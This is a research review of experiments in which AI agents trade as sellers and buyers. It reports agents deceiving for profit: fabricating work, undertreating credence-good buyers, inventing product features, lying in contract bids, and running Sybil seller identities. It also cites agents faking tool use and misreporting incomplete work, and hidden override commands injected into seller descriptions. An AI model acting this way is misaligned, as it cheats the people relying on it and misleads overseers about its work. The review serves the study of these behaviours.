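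To test how buyers respond to false claims, Bansal and colleagues had some businesses add fake awards, invented reviews or warnings about competitors to their descriptions. Others added hidden commands meant to override the buyer's instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of the tactics. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much more vulnerable, and often made all their payments to the manipulative business when it used hidden commands. The two small models also made more payments to businesses that added fake awards and reviews.

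The resistant buyers may have ignored all awards rather than recognised the false ones. The comparison can't distinguish between the two because the honest businesses had no awards to advertise. If buyers ignore all awards, reliable sellers have no reason to earn a credential like the one in Mittal's model.

### Spotting fabricated work

In that marketplace, a buyer could ask about most of what it needed to know. Fabricated work is harder to spot when the buyer has nothing to compare it with. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) tested 12 models on questions about 24 events, with a panel of real supporting data, a panel in which every number was invented, or no panel. The models committed to an answer in 37.6% of cases with real data, 36.8% with invented data, and 24.5% with no panel. The three Claude models committed 40.3% of the time with either panel and 1.4% without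 one.

The invented data persuaded the models as much as the real data did, but the author had made the invented numbers consistent with one another so that no arithmetic check could reveal the substitution. The result therefore shows that the models gave weight to evidence they could not check when they could have declined to answer, but it does not show that they were careless.

A buyer model's ability to recognise fabrications when asked is a poor guide to what it will accept during a task. In *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026), three "flash" models (a smaller, cheaper class) and Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether passages from sets of news articles used for forecasting were fabricated. They labelled 97.9% of the fabricated passages as fabricated, but also 45.7% of the genuine ones. When the same fake articles appeared during a forecasting task, the models based their forecasts on the invented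 events.

*HALLMARK* (2026) tested citation checkers and found that GPT-5.1 had a detection score of 0.85 for citations that the researchers had altered and 0.66 for citations that a language model had made up. A benchmark built from altered genuine work may therefore overstate how well buyers would detect an AI seller's fabrications.

Auditors judge AI-produced research much more accurately when they can see records of how it was done. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a study by Luo and colleagues in which auditors looked for hidden flaws in research done by AI systems, where half the cases were sound. The auditors were right 53.7% of the time when they saw only the manuscript, barely better than chance, and 81.5% when they also saw files from the work itself. The files help only if they are authentic. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI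 models, into agents that broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. At least 96 of about 1,300 records showed clear signs of faked tool use.

People also do better when they are looking for fakes. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* covers a study in which radiologists correctly identified 75% of AI-generated medical images and 83.4% of real ones, regardless of experience. The UK examiners mentioned earlier were marking exams as usual, and they missed nearly all the AI-written answers.

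### Whether a and b are known

If a buyer accepts whatever the judge does not flag, some of these tests provide rough counterparts to a and b, the chances in the single-sale model that genuine and fabricated work will pass. For the research audits, we can calculate only the difference, a − b, which is twice the accuracy minus one when there are equal numbers of sound and flawed cases.

| Work judged | Genuine accepted (a) | Fabricated or flawed accepted (b) | Difference |
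|---|---|---|---|
| News passages, by four AI models | 54% | 2% | 52 points |
| Medical images, by radiologists | 83% | 25% | 58 points |
| AI research, from the manuscript alone | – | – | 7 points |
| AI research, with files from the work | – | – | 63 points |

In the contract example with no visibility, genuine work pays at least as well as fabrication only if the planner accepts it at least 50 percentage points more often. A planner that judged summaries the way the four models judged news would just meet this condition, but it would reject so much genuine work that an honest seller would lose about half a cent per attempt. The honest seller would break even at a price of about 11 cents, and the planner could still gain slightly at that price because nearly everything it accepted would be genuine. If the planner instead judged as the auditors did from the manuscript alone, it would need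 to know the truth in about 46% of cases for genuine work to pay as well as fabrication. That is nearly as often as a planner that could not tell the two apart.

These are illustrations, since none of the tests measured a and b for a real purchase. The models and radiologists were looking for fakes and were under no pressure to accept anything, whereas a planner is mainly trying to finish a contract review. The mix of real and fake work in a test can also affect how suspicious a judge is, and buyers in a market seldom know the mix.

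Real settings tend to provide only some of the data needed. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* reports that AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers in the BadScientist experiments, but this value for b means little without the same reviewers' acceptance rate for genuine papers. An audit in *The Lancet* found 4,046 apparently fabricated references in 2,810 published biomedical papers, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. We can't calculate b from that count because nobody knows how many other fabricated references editors and reviewers caught before publication.

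### Rates without customers

In these tests, sellers did not lose customers by fabricating or gain them by doing the work. Guo, Smyth and their colleagues gave each agent a task and read its report, but nobody decided whether to hire it again. Bansal and colleagues' marketplace had competing businesses, but neither buyers nor sellers had to learn from earlier purchases. The measured rates are therefore best treated as starting points for a market, before sales have favoured one kind of seller over another.

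Competition could make undisclosed failures more or less common. The instruction to report problems reduced them substantially, so an operator that lost business whenever buyers caught its agent hiding a failure could easily add it. But if buyers kept rejecting work when the agent admitted a gap, the operator would have a reason to remove the instruction.

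## Market experiments with AI agents that vary what buyers can see and enforce

Sellers that can lose customers may behave differently from agents that only take a test, and market rules may affect how often these sellers cheat. A planner buying a contract summary might see its true quality before accepting it, learn the quality afterwards, or receive compensation if the summary is wrong. Seeing the quality beforehand lets the planner refuse bad work, while learning it later helps only with the next purchase. Compensation can make up for a bad purchase, but somebody must first recognise the fault.

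Since December 2025, researchers have tested some of these protections in simulated markets where AI agents trade with one another.

### Three ways to cheat a customer

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) gave AI agents a standard economics experiment on credence goods. Every agent ran on the November 2025 version of GPT-5.1. Each market had four sellers and four buyers. A buyer had either a major or a minor problem, with equal probability, and did not know which, while the seller always diagnosed it correctly. A major treatment cost the seller 6 and solved either problem. A minor treatment cost 2 and solved only a minor problem. A solved problem was worth 10 to the buyer and an unsolved one nothing.

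Sellers post a price for each treatment, for example 4 for the minor treatment and 8 for the major one. A buyer that chooses a seller must accept whichever treatment the seller provides and whichever posted price it charges. A buyer that stays out of the market receives 1.6.

| Problem | What the seller does | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Gives the major treatment, charges 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
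| Major | Gives the minor treatment, charges 8 | 6 | −8 | −2 |
| Minor | Gives the minor treatment, charges 4 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Minor | Gives the minor treatment, charges 8 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Minor | Gives the major treatment, charges 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Undertreatment means giving the minor treatment for a major problem. Here it earns the seller an extra 4 and costs the buyer 10. Overcharging means giving the minor treatment and charging for the major one. The undertreating seller in the table also overcharges. When the problem is minor, overcharging moves 4 from the buyer to the seller but wastes nothing. Overtreatment means giving the major treatment for a minor problem, which wastes 4.

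Of the three, undertreatment is the closest to a fabricated contract summary. But the buyer can tell from the payoff that the problem remains, while the planner may not find out that the summary was fabricated. Overtreatment and overcharging can stay hidden because the buyer's problem is solved in either case.

### Liability and verifiability in a single sale

Erlei and Meub compared a market without rules to markets with verifiability or liability. Under verifiability, the buyer can see which treatment it received, so the seller must charge the price for that treatment. This prevents overcharging, but the buyer still cannot tell whether the treatment was the right one. Verifiability is therefore much weaker than full visibility as the term is used for contract summaries. Under liability, the seller must solve the buyer's problem. The simulation enforced this by removing the option to undertreat,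 so no buyer had to prove a fault or claim compensation.

In theory, verifiability should still work, because buyers can infer a seller's intentions from its prices. At prices of 3 and 7, a seller makes 1 on either treatment and has no reason to give the wrong one. At 4 and 7, it makes 2 on the minor treatment and 1 on the major one, so buyers should expect the minor treatment every time. Competition should leave only sellers that make the same profit on both. The four buyers and four sellers would then gain a total of 24, compared with 12 in a market without rules, where every seller would give the minor treatment.

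The researchers also varied the sellers' goals with a sentence in the prompt. Some sellers were given no goal, while others were told to maximise their own payoff, care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, or maximise the two sides' combined payoff. Each combination of goal and rule ran in 50 single-sale markets.

Without rules, nearly all buyers bought when sellers were maximising the combined payoff, but otherwise they stayed out of the market. With verifiability, they also bought from sellers with no stated goal. With liability, every buyer bought, whatever the sellers' goal.

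Liability worked because buyers did not have to predict what sellers would do. A buyer knew it would receive 10 minus the price. Sellers with no stated goal, and those maximising their own payoff, charged about 8 for either treatment, which left the buyer with about 2, still more than it would get by staying out.

Under verifiability, buyers needed to consider sellers' profits, and they apparently did not. Sellers with no stated goal charged about 4 and 7 for the two treatments and mostly intended to undertreat. A buyer who foresaw this would expect a gain of only 1 (an even chance of receiving 10, minus the price of 4), but all the buyers bought. Sellers maximising their own payoff charged about 5 and 9. These prices give the same profit on both treatments and should have signalled honesty, but no buyer bought. The buyers avoided a bad deal, since many of these sellers intended to cheat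 anyway, but they may have refused only because they thought 9 was too much.

### Sixteen rounds of trade

Erlei and Meub also ran 16-round markets without liability, repeating each combination 15 times. Buyers learned their payoff after every round. In half of the combinations, buyers could also recognise sellers across rounds, so each buyer could remember how a seller had treated it. Buyers could not see each other's experiences.

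The table compares these markets with the 2011 experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in which people played the same game. Each cell shows the share of buyers that traded, followed by the share of major problems that sellers undertreated.

| Sellers | No rules | Reputation | Verifiability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73%, 73% | 85%, 64% | 88%, 53% | 93%, 36% |
| AI, no stated goal | 77%, 100% | 88%, 87% | 99%, 100% | 100%, 99% |
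| AI, own payoff | 67%, 100% | 78%, 100% | 89%, 97% | 100%, 100% |
| AI, fairness | 100%, 2% | 99%, 5% | 94%, 0% | 100%, 2% |
| AI, combined payoff | 100%, 6% | 100%, 3% | 100%, 3% | 94%, 13% |

Repetition brought buyers into the market because sellers cut their prices over the first few rounds, but it did little to make sellers honest. Sellers with no stated goal undertreated slightly less often when buyers could recognise them, but still did so 87% of the time. Sellers maximising their own payoff undertreated almost every major problem under every rule.

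Buyers often paid too much for the minor treatment. In markets without verifiability, sellers maximising their own payoff received about 4 per sale. A buyer that always gets the minor treatment has its problem solved only half the time, so it gains about 1 on average and would do better to stay out of the market. Verifiability cut the average price paid to sellers with no stated goal from 4.7 to 2.7, because these sellers could no longer charge the major price for a minor treatment. This moved about 2 per sale from sellers to buyers without improving the treatment.

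The paper also reports large, contradictory effects on total income. When buyers could recognise sellers, income rose by more than a third if the sellers had no stated goal, but fell by more than a third if they were maximising their own payoff. These changes seem to come mostly from an uneven mix of major and minor problems. Prices only move money between buyers and sellers, so total income depends on who traded, which treatments they received and how many problems were major. The experiment was designed so that half the problems would be major, but the published figures imply that minor problems made up about 73% of those treated in the market where income rose sharply, and only about 40% in the market with the lowest income.

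The next table shows the reported income per round and, in brackets, the income recalculated with the same trading and treatment rates but assuming that half the problems are major.

| AI sellers | No rules | Reputation | Verifiability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stated goal | 14.6 (10.7) | 20.2 (12.7) | 8.0 (11.9) | 15.2 (12.0) |
| Own payoff | 15.2 (10.1) | 9.8 (10.8) | 9.9 (11.7) | 12.6 (12.0) |
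| Fairness | 22.2 (21.7) | 21.4 (21.3) | 19.6 (20.0) | 21.0 (21.3) |
| Combined payoff | 21.7 (22.5) | 21.4 (21.0) | 23.5 (23.1) | 21.2 (21.1) |

After this correction, every market in the first two rows earns between 10 and 13, close to the 12 that theory predicts when all sellers undertreat. Neither reputation nor verifiability makes much difference, but the sellers' goal does. Sellers that cared about fairness or the combined payoff brought their markets close to the maximum of 24.

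Without verifiability, sellers maximising the combined payoff each lost between 0.8 and 1.1 per round because their prices were too low to cover the cost of major treatments. A real operator would have to subsidise such an agent or change its instructions.

### How people differed

In the experiment with people, verifiability reduced undertreatment from 73% to 53%, and adding reputation reduced it to 36%. Buyers also spread out more in the human markets, where each active seller served about 1.6 buyers per round, compared with 2.5 to 4 in the AI markets, where most buyers went to the cheapest seller.

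A likely reason for the difference is that human sellers vary. Some dislike cheating, so a buyer who leaves a bad seller has a reasonable chance of finding a better one. In an AI market, all four sellers had the same model and the same goal, so a dissatisfied buyer could usually only switch from one undertreating seller to another. Having identical sellers also limits what the experiment can show about adverse selection. They can all choose to cheat, which is moral hazard, but there is no worse type of seller to take over the market.

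Erlei and Meub conclude that AI markets were often more efficient than human ones. But the efficiency figures have different baselines, because human sellers without customers received 1.6 per round while AI sellers in the same position received nothing. The AI figures also include the uneven mix of problems, so the comparison is shaky.

The results depend on the prompt, since one sentence about goals reduced undertreatment from nearly all major problems to hardly any. They also come from only one model. The instructions described a game between "Player A" and "Player B" and avoided morally loaded words, which is good practice in an economics experiment but may have made cheating look like an ordinary move. An agent told it was summarising a contract for a client might have been more honest.

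### Sellers that stake money on their claims

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, tested compensation. In TruthMarketTwin, their simulated online shop, ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o (a 2024 model), trade for ten rounds. Sellers choose whether to make high- or low-quality products and which quality to advertise. Buyers see the advertised quality, the price and the seller's ratings, and learn the true quality after they buy. The program records the true quality, so there are no disputes about it.

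A high-quality product costs 4 to make, sells for 8 and is worth 12 to the buyer. A low-quality one costs 2, sells for 3 and is worth 4. A seller therefore earns 4 from honestly selling a high-quality product and 1 from honestly selling a low-quality one. A seller that passes off a low-quality product as high-quality earns 6, and the buyer loses 4.

In half of the markets, sellers could attach a warrant to a product, staking 8 on the truth of their quality claim. A buyer that received low quality under a high-quality warrant could pay 1 to challenge it and collect the stake. If buyers successfully challenge a false claim with probability p, the seller earns an average of 6 − 8p on it, which is less than the honest margin of 4 once p exceeds 1/4. Buyers should always challenge a false claim, since they know it is false and would gain 7.

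The threshold of 1/4 compares profit per product, but sellers also had a production budget of 18 per round. That budget covers four high-quality products, which earn 16 if the seller is honest, or nine low-quality ones, which earn 9 × (6 − 8p) if the seller lies about all of them. A seller maximizing profit from its whole budget would earn more by being honest only if it expected more than about 53% of its false claims to be challenged.

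Without warrants, sellers falsely advertised an average of only 46 of the 357 products sold in each run, or 13%. A seller interested only in profit would have lied about every product. Buyers had plenty of money and bought everything on offer, so bad ratings didn't reduce sales. Sellers averaged about 12 per round, when they could have made up to 54 by lying.

With warrants, false sales fell to 14 out of 462, or 3%, and the share of products that were truly high-quality rose from 61% to 79%. Sellers' total profit rose from 1,234 to 1,625 and buyers' total gain from 776 to 1,485. Each figure is an average over five runs.

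The published totals suggest that no seller paid a penalty, although the result looks like the effect of one. The sellers earned 84 from the 14 false sales, or 6 each, which is the full profit from lying. The buyers' total also matches what they would have received without compensation. Either no buyer won a challenge or the totals leave out the money that changed hands. Sellers could also lie without attaching a warrant, and since every product sold, they would have kept the 6, so a seller that understood this had the same reason to lie in both markets.

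The sellers probably became more honest because their instructions set out the penalty for a false warrant, with worked examples. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that describing a penalty can change an AI seller's behaviour, but it does not test the threshold of 1/4.

The study also shows how sensitive these sellers were to wording. Lei and colleagues opened a message channel between sellers and posted a notice about higher platform fees, a price war or a large loan payment due within a week. They expected this pressure to encourage cheating. The table shows the average number of false sales per run.

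| Notice to sellers | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| No channel or notice | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Higher platform fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Price war | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Loan payment due | 9.6 | 1.0 |

Sellers cheated less in every market with a notice than in the market without one, even though no notice changed prices, costs or penalties. In markets with ratings only, adding a notice and a channel where sellers could talk to each other reduced false sales more than adding warrants alone, but it is unclear whether the notice or the channel made the difference. In the price war, results varied between runs by almost as much as their averages, so warrants had no clear effect.

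In every round, the researchers also asked each seller whether it would sell low quality for profit or stay honest if this were the last round. Every seller chose profit every time. But sellers did not rush to make low-quality products at the end of the experiment. The number of such products, including those advertised honestly, stayed between about 10 and 13 per round from the second round onwards. The question offered two ready-made answers, one of which mentioned maximising profit, so it is a poor guide to what an agent would do unprompted.

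TruthMarketTwin does not show adverse selection either, because no seller lost a sale. With or without warrants, its buyers learned the quality only after each purchase, so the warrants affected just the chance of compensation.

### When the buyer decides what to pay

*Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) studies a market of 25 agents that do real tasks and judge one another's work. Five agents run on each of Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GLM 4.7 Flash. The tasks come from three benchmarks and include data queries, document work and coding. Every agent can post jobs for others and bid for theirs. The benchmarks score the work from 0 to 1. The buyer inspects the work without seeing the score and pays between half and all of the winning bid.

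A seller in this market chooses which model does the job and how much reasoning it does, and keeps whatever it saves, so it can cut costs much as the seller of contract summaries does. The buyer also has an incentive to judge the work harshly, because it can then keep up to half the price. Partial payment is a kind of compensation for bad work, but it depends on the buyer's own judgement.

Buyers recognised excellent work and obvious failures, but among tasks that scored above 0 and below 0.5, the correlation between quality and payment was only 0.16. A seller could therefore expect little extra money for turning a very bad result into a mediocre one. Buyers also paid less than 95% of the bid for 14% of the work that scored at least 0.5.

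With trade, the value of a completed task, adjusted for quality and minus computing costs, was still 1.58 times as high as when agents did their own tasks. Some models gradually became mainly buyers and others mainly sellers.

When one agent hired another, the second also hired the first much more often than the roughly 8% of cases expected by chance. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that agents looked for partners they could trust. Complementary skills could also produce such pairs, since a coding agent and a data agent might need each other regardless of trust.

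Agents that had paid a larger share of their agreed prices tended to finish richer (correlation 0.44). The researchers suggest that the market gradually pushed out bad payers. But payment history accounts for only about 19% of the variation in wealth, and richer agents can more easily afford to pay in full. Some models may also be better at both earning money and judging work. Even if reputation did cause the difference, the finding concerns buyers' reputations for paying, so it provides little evidence about whether reputation can keep sellers honest.

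When agents in another test could see which model family their trading partners came from, they traded much less with agents from other families, and neither quality nor wealth improved. Knowing the seller's model family gave buyers no information about the particular piece of work, so they may have relied on familiarity.

Telling agents in Diagon to be honest or collaborative did not consistently reduce payment disputes, whereas a sentence about fairness almost eliminated undertreatment in the credence goods experiment. The tasks may explain the difference. A seller in the credence goods game knows which treatment is right and only has to choose it, while an honest buyer in Diagon can still underpay by misjudging the work. Diagon's mix of five models makes its findings less dependent on any one of them, although all five are fairly cheap to run.

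### Hidden skill and low bids

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulates a job market, AI-Work, in which each worker's skill at each type of task is hidden from everyone, including the worker. A worker's public reputation depends on how well it has performed. In each round, a worker either bids for jobs or trains and gives up the chance of income.

In the main experiments, workers do no real work. A formula sets the quality of each job from the worker's hidden skill, so poor work always reflects a lack of ability and nobody can fabricate. Another formula replaces the buyer and scores each bid 60% on reputation and 40% on price. This formula always counts reputation, whereas the GPT-5.1 buyers can ignore it and pick the cheapest seller.

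Eight models from 2025 and two simple bidding programs competed over 100 rounds. The open model GPT-OSS-120B won the largest market share, 15%. Its winning bids averaged only 55% of the posted budget, and its reputation was among the best, at 3.34 on a five-star scale. GPT-5 came second with 14%, although its reputation of 2.80 was the second-worst of the ten. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best reputation, 3.36, but won only 11%.

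A good reputation was therefore not enough to win the most work, even when the buyer weighted reputation more heavily than price. This is only weak evidence of adverse selection, because a worker can have a low average reputation and still be very good at the type of task it usually bids for.

Prompts also affected the results here. In a separate comparison using only GPT-5, agents told to assess their own skills, study their rivals and plan ahead each won 14.3% of the market, compared with 9.7% for agents given a standard prompt to reason step by step. The first group's average reputation was slightly lower, at 2.83 compared with 2.97. The extra instructions evidently did more to help agents win work than to improve the work they did.

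Chiu and colleagues also showed workers the previous round's winning bids, which led them to undercut one another. Across many versions of the market, winning bids late in the experiment fell from 71% to 61% of the budget. In the main comparison, workers also trained less, since winning on price gave them less reason to invest in skill. Revealing prices without revealing the quality of the work can therefore lower that quality.

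Paying by results had the opposite effect. A worker whose job scored 0.6 received 60% of its bid. The average benefit to clients rose from 0.31 to 0.66 on the researchers' scale, and it rose in every version they tried. Training also increased on average, though not in every version. Under this rule, clients pay less for poor work without having to refuse it, but only because the program has the exact quality score of every job. A planner that cannot judge its contract summary could not calculate the payment.

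The researchers suspect, but did not test, that free and perfect checking would make reputation unnecessary and turn the market into a competition on price.

### Whether a longer horizon would help

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the time horizon. Doing so would require comparing sellers that differ only in how much future trade they expect.

Moving from one round to 16 in the credence goods experiment also gave agents a record of past prices and payoffs, and gave competition time to bring prices down. The extra rounds increased trade, but sellers maximising their own payoff, who had intended to cheat in the single sale, cheated from the first round of the longer game. They never built a good reputation that they might have exploited in a known last round. TruthMarketTwin always ran for ten rounds, and the comparison of models in AI-Work always ran for 100.

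In Diagon's normal market, the program removed the poorest agent every six rounds and copied the richest. In a harsher version, it removed three agents every three rounds, six times the usual rate, and both the quality of the work and the agents' wealth fell sharply.

One would expect this if agents with a short future made less effort. But faster turnover also removes experienced agents, breaks up trading relationships, leaves buyers with shorter records and puts every agent under more pressure to avoid coming last. Liu and colleagues call faster turnover a compound stress test.

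A cleaner experiment would let two groups of agents trade for ten rounds under the same rules, then tell one group that trade will probably stop soon and the other that it will probably continue for a long time. Both groups would have the same experience and records, so any difference in how often they fabricated in the next round would come from what they expected.

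## Market experiments with AI agents whose deception adapts

An AI agent that sells fabricated contract summaries and starts losing customers might begin reading the contracts, fabricate less, make its fabrications more convincing, or start again under a new name. A direct test of how much this adaptation matters would put genuine sellers, non-adaptive fabricators and adaptive fabricators in one market, then vary what buyers can see and how many rounds they trade. The non-adaptive fabricators would have to fabricate as often on average as the adaptive ones. Otherwise, any difference between the two groups might come from the amount of fabrication rather than from adaptation.

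Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. Liu and colleagues changed the rules of a market for real work, but did not sort its sellers into those who were honest and those who fabricated. Other studies from 2026 cover parts of the question, with sellers that change their wording, how much they invent, or their names.

### Learning to win a bid

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had AI agents bid against each other for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each agent had a private profile of its real skills, costs and timelines. A client, played by GPT-4o, chose a winner based on the bidders' statements and never learned whether they were true. Another GPT-4o agent, which could see the profiles, counted the false claims. The bidders ran on six models from 2025: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2, Qwen3-Max-Preview and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

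The agents learned by reflection. Each read the record of a bidding session, including its rival's statements, drew a lesson from it and rewrote its own instructions once. The underlying model stayed the same. The table shows the results averaged across the six models.

| Instructions | Stage | Bids won | Sessions with a false claim | False claims per session | Density of false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
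| Deception not mentioned | Before learning | 6% | 88% | 3.3 | 48% |
| Deception not mentioned | After learning | 37% | 94% | 3.7 | 63% |
| Deception permitted | Before learning | 7% | 94% | 3.6 | 67% |
| Deception permitted | After learning | 41% | 95% | 3.8 | 76% |

(Ying and colleagues define density as the share of turns that contain a false claim. The figures before learning come from sessions with a single proposal, where that share should equal the share of sessions with a false claim, so density must measure something finer there.)

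Two equally strong bidders would each win about half the time, so the agents in the table probably had the weaker profile in most scenarios. Permission to deceive hardly helped them before they learned, because they were already making false claims in 88% of sessions without it. Permission mainly led them to put more false claims in each bid, and a client that believes three false claims has little reason to prefer a bid with four.

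In another test, also before any learning, bidders could question each other over several turns. The reported win rate was higher without permission to deceive in six of seven model pairings, and equal in the other. When Kimi K2 faced Qwen, for example, the win rate was 80% without permission and 66% with it, while density was 36% and 62% respectively. Ying and colleagues conclude that restraint works better than indiscriminate lying. This is plausible, since each false claim gives a rival something to attack. But they report only one win rate per pair. If both bidders had the same instructions, a higher rate means that one bidder did better at the other's expense.

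The density of lies rose after learning for all six models, with or without permission, and so did the win rate. The averages suggest that denser lying does not explain the extra wins. Agents without permission had a density of 63% after learning, slightly below the 67% of untrained agents with permission, yet they won 37% of their bids, compared with 7% for the untrained agents. The trained agents probably won more because they had learned what the client wanted to hear.

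Some agents were explicitly guided to aim for honesty when they reflected. Under this guidance, Gemini won every bid with a density of about 40%, but Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents that reflected without this guidance. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher count as extra rhetorical effort, but they define it as the number of distinct deceptive claims, so under that definition these results do not show that honesty wins bids.

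Deceptive strategies also transferred better than honest strategies to nine new scenarios. Gemini and Qwen won all nine after learning to deceive, while Qwen won 67% after learning to be honest.

Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that rare alternatives cannot displace once it is common. A single revision of the agents' instructions is not enough to establish that. The agents also risked nothing by lying, because the client never discovered the truth and had no record of past bidders.

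### Sellers that rewrite their listings

*Toolflation* followed sellers of real goods through 19 rounds of rewriting. On each of two platforms, Amazon and Instagram, ten data-gathering tools from a public store competed to answer 360 questions, such as the price of a product or the number of followers an account had. The researchers first ran every tool on every product or account, so they knew which questions each tool could answer. The buyers were Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 5, and Codex, running on GPT-5.6 Sol. They saw only the tools' descriptions and never learned whether they had chosen well.

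An AI seller could rewrite its tool's description before each round. The seller saw a sample of the tool's output, its rivals' descriptions and how many times buyers had chosen each tool. It had no memory of earlier rounds, so it could adapt only to this information.

With the vendors' original descriptions, buyers chose a suitable tool for about 89% of the Amazon questions. Sellers running on Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash claimed more than the vendors had, but buyers' success rate ended at most seven percentage points lower and often improved. Sellers running on Gemini 3.8 Flash copied the most popular descriptions until they all sounded alike. Buyers then picked whichever tool came first in a shuffled list 61–79% of the time. Their success rate fell to about 30% on Amazon, close to the rate expected from random choice, and from 77% to 40% on Instagram.

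A buyer that knew what every tool could do would succeed on 98% of the Amazon questions, so not knowing tool quality lowered buyers' success rate by about 9 percentage points at the start and 68 at the end. On Instagram, where the best possible success rate was 94%, the loss grew from 17 points to 54.

The experiment also isolates adverse selection, because the tools did not change and no seller could save money by doing worse work. Quality fell only because buyers chose different tools. On each platform, four of the ten tools could answer fewer than a tenth of the questions. No buyer chose them at first, but buyers in the markets with Gemini sellers eventually chose them between a quarter and two fifths of the time.

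Claude, GPT, Grok and DeepSeek sellers had the same opportunity to exaggerate but mostly did not. They may show less restraint in other tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol exaggerated little here, but Smyth and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 models gave misleading accounts of nearly all the file reviews they had left incomplete.

### One seller with nine names

A fabricator can also keep selling the same goods and change its name. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a used-car market with 12 sellers and 12 buyers over 50 rounds. One deceptive operator controlled three, six or nine of the sellers, an arrangement called a Sybil attack. All its cars were in poor condition and worth $5,000 each, but it advertised them as better and wrote in a different style under each name. The sellers ran on Gemini 3 Flash, and the buyers ran on Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

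Buyers saw up to five listings at a time, with prices and sellers' ratings. They learned a car's true condition after buying it and could then vote on whether the description was accurate. A seller's rating was the share of positive votes among its last ten. When a deceptive name's rating fell below 0.3, the operator replaced it with a new name rated 0.8.

When the operator sold under three names, it took less than 5% of the market's revenue. With nine names, it controlled three quarters of the sellers but took only 10–17% of the revenue, depending on the buyers' model, so the buyers were clearly avoiding many of its cars.

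Trade also fell, from about ten purchases per round when there were three deceptive names to six when there were nine. Karten and colleagues attribute this to buyers' caution, but buyers also had fewer honest sellers to choose from, because the market always had 12 sellers and the six added deceptive names replaced honest ones. With nine deceptive names and one car listed per seller, a buyer looking at five random listings would have found none from an honest seller about 16% of the time.

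Honest sellers kept nearly perfect ratings, while deceptive names averaged 0.4 to 0.5, but ordinary buyers did not use the difference systematically. The rating system also helped the operator, because a new name started with a much higher rating than an exposed cheat had. Friedman and Resnick's remedy was to start newcomers at a disadvantage.

The researchers then made the buyers more sceptical by giving them instructions that listed typical prices for cars in each condition, warned that some sellers lie, and asked buyers to weigh the description against the seller's rating and their own experience. In a market with six deceptive names and Gemini buyers, this reduced the operator's share of revenue by about 30%, with little change in the volume of trade. Buyers went from heavy losses to roughly breaking even.

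Training a buyer to detect deceptive sellers helped little. Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, detected 88% of them before training and 92% after. Detection varied between 87% and 95% during training, so the improvement may be due to chance. The trained buyer also bought from honest sellers only 17–33% of the time.

The operator in this experiment changed its name by a fixed rule, not through learning, and always sold poor cars. Many of its names may never have needed replacing, since buyers who avoid a seller also stop voting on it, which can leave its rating above 0.3. Measuring the damage done by new names would require a comparison with an operator that had to keep its old ones.

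### Merchants that invent features

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* built markets from the catalogues of 3,350 real brands, in which AI merchants wrote the product listings and changed how much they invented. Each merchant saw some of its product's true features, along with its rivals' listings. The study measured fabrication as the share of a merchant's added features that the product's full record did not support. The merchants ran on four models from 2024 and 2025: Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

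When AI buyers compared an honest listing with a version padded with invented features, they chose the padded one at least 80% of the time, and usually more than 90%. In the single-sale model's terms, fabricated work was more likely to pass than genuine work.

When merchants were under pressure to win by any means and were not told to be honest, they invented 82–99% of the features they added, depending on the model. The researchers tried six ways of asking for honesty, including a polite request, a strict order, an ethical appeal and a checklist, but fabrication still ranged from 43% to 93%. Only a warning that fabrication would damage the merchant's reputation made a large difference, and it worked much better on some models than on others.

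| Merchant's model | Fabrication with the reputation warning |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81% |

In *Toolflation*, by contrast, one sentence asking Gemini 3.8 Flash sellers to claim only what their tools returned kept exaggeration mild. Those sellers ran on a newer model and could compare each claim with a sample of their tool's output. They were also under less explicit pressure, since the only goal in their instructions was to get chosen more often.

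### A penalty based on complaints

The platform in this market cannot check whether a product has the features its merchant claims, so the researchers designed a penalty based only on complaints. Each round, the platform records D, the share of a merchant's buyers who complain. These include both buyers who were misled and buyers who got what they paid for but complained by mistake.

The platform estimates the rate of mistaken complaints from the merchants with the fewest complaints, on the assumption that these merchants are nearly honest. It then sets a threshold, τ, somewhat higher. In the experiment, 5% of satisfied buyers complained and the threshold was 7.5%. A merchant below the threshold pays no penalty. Above it, the merchant's reputation, r, which runs from 0 to 1, falls by

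c × (1 + λr) × (D − τ).

Here c sets the overall severity and λ makes the penalty heavier for merchants with better reputations. Buyers examine a trusted merchant's claims less closely, so each complaint against it is likely to represent more undetected fabrication. With λ at about 3.6, the same complaints cost a merchant with a perfect reputation 4.6 times as much reputation as they cost one with a reputation near zero. A lower reputation reduces sales, but reputation recovers gradually if complaints stop.

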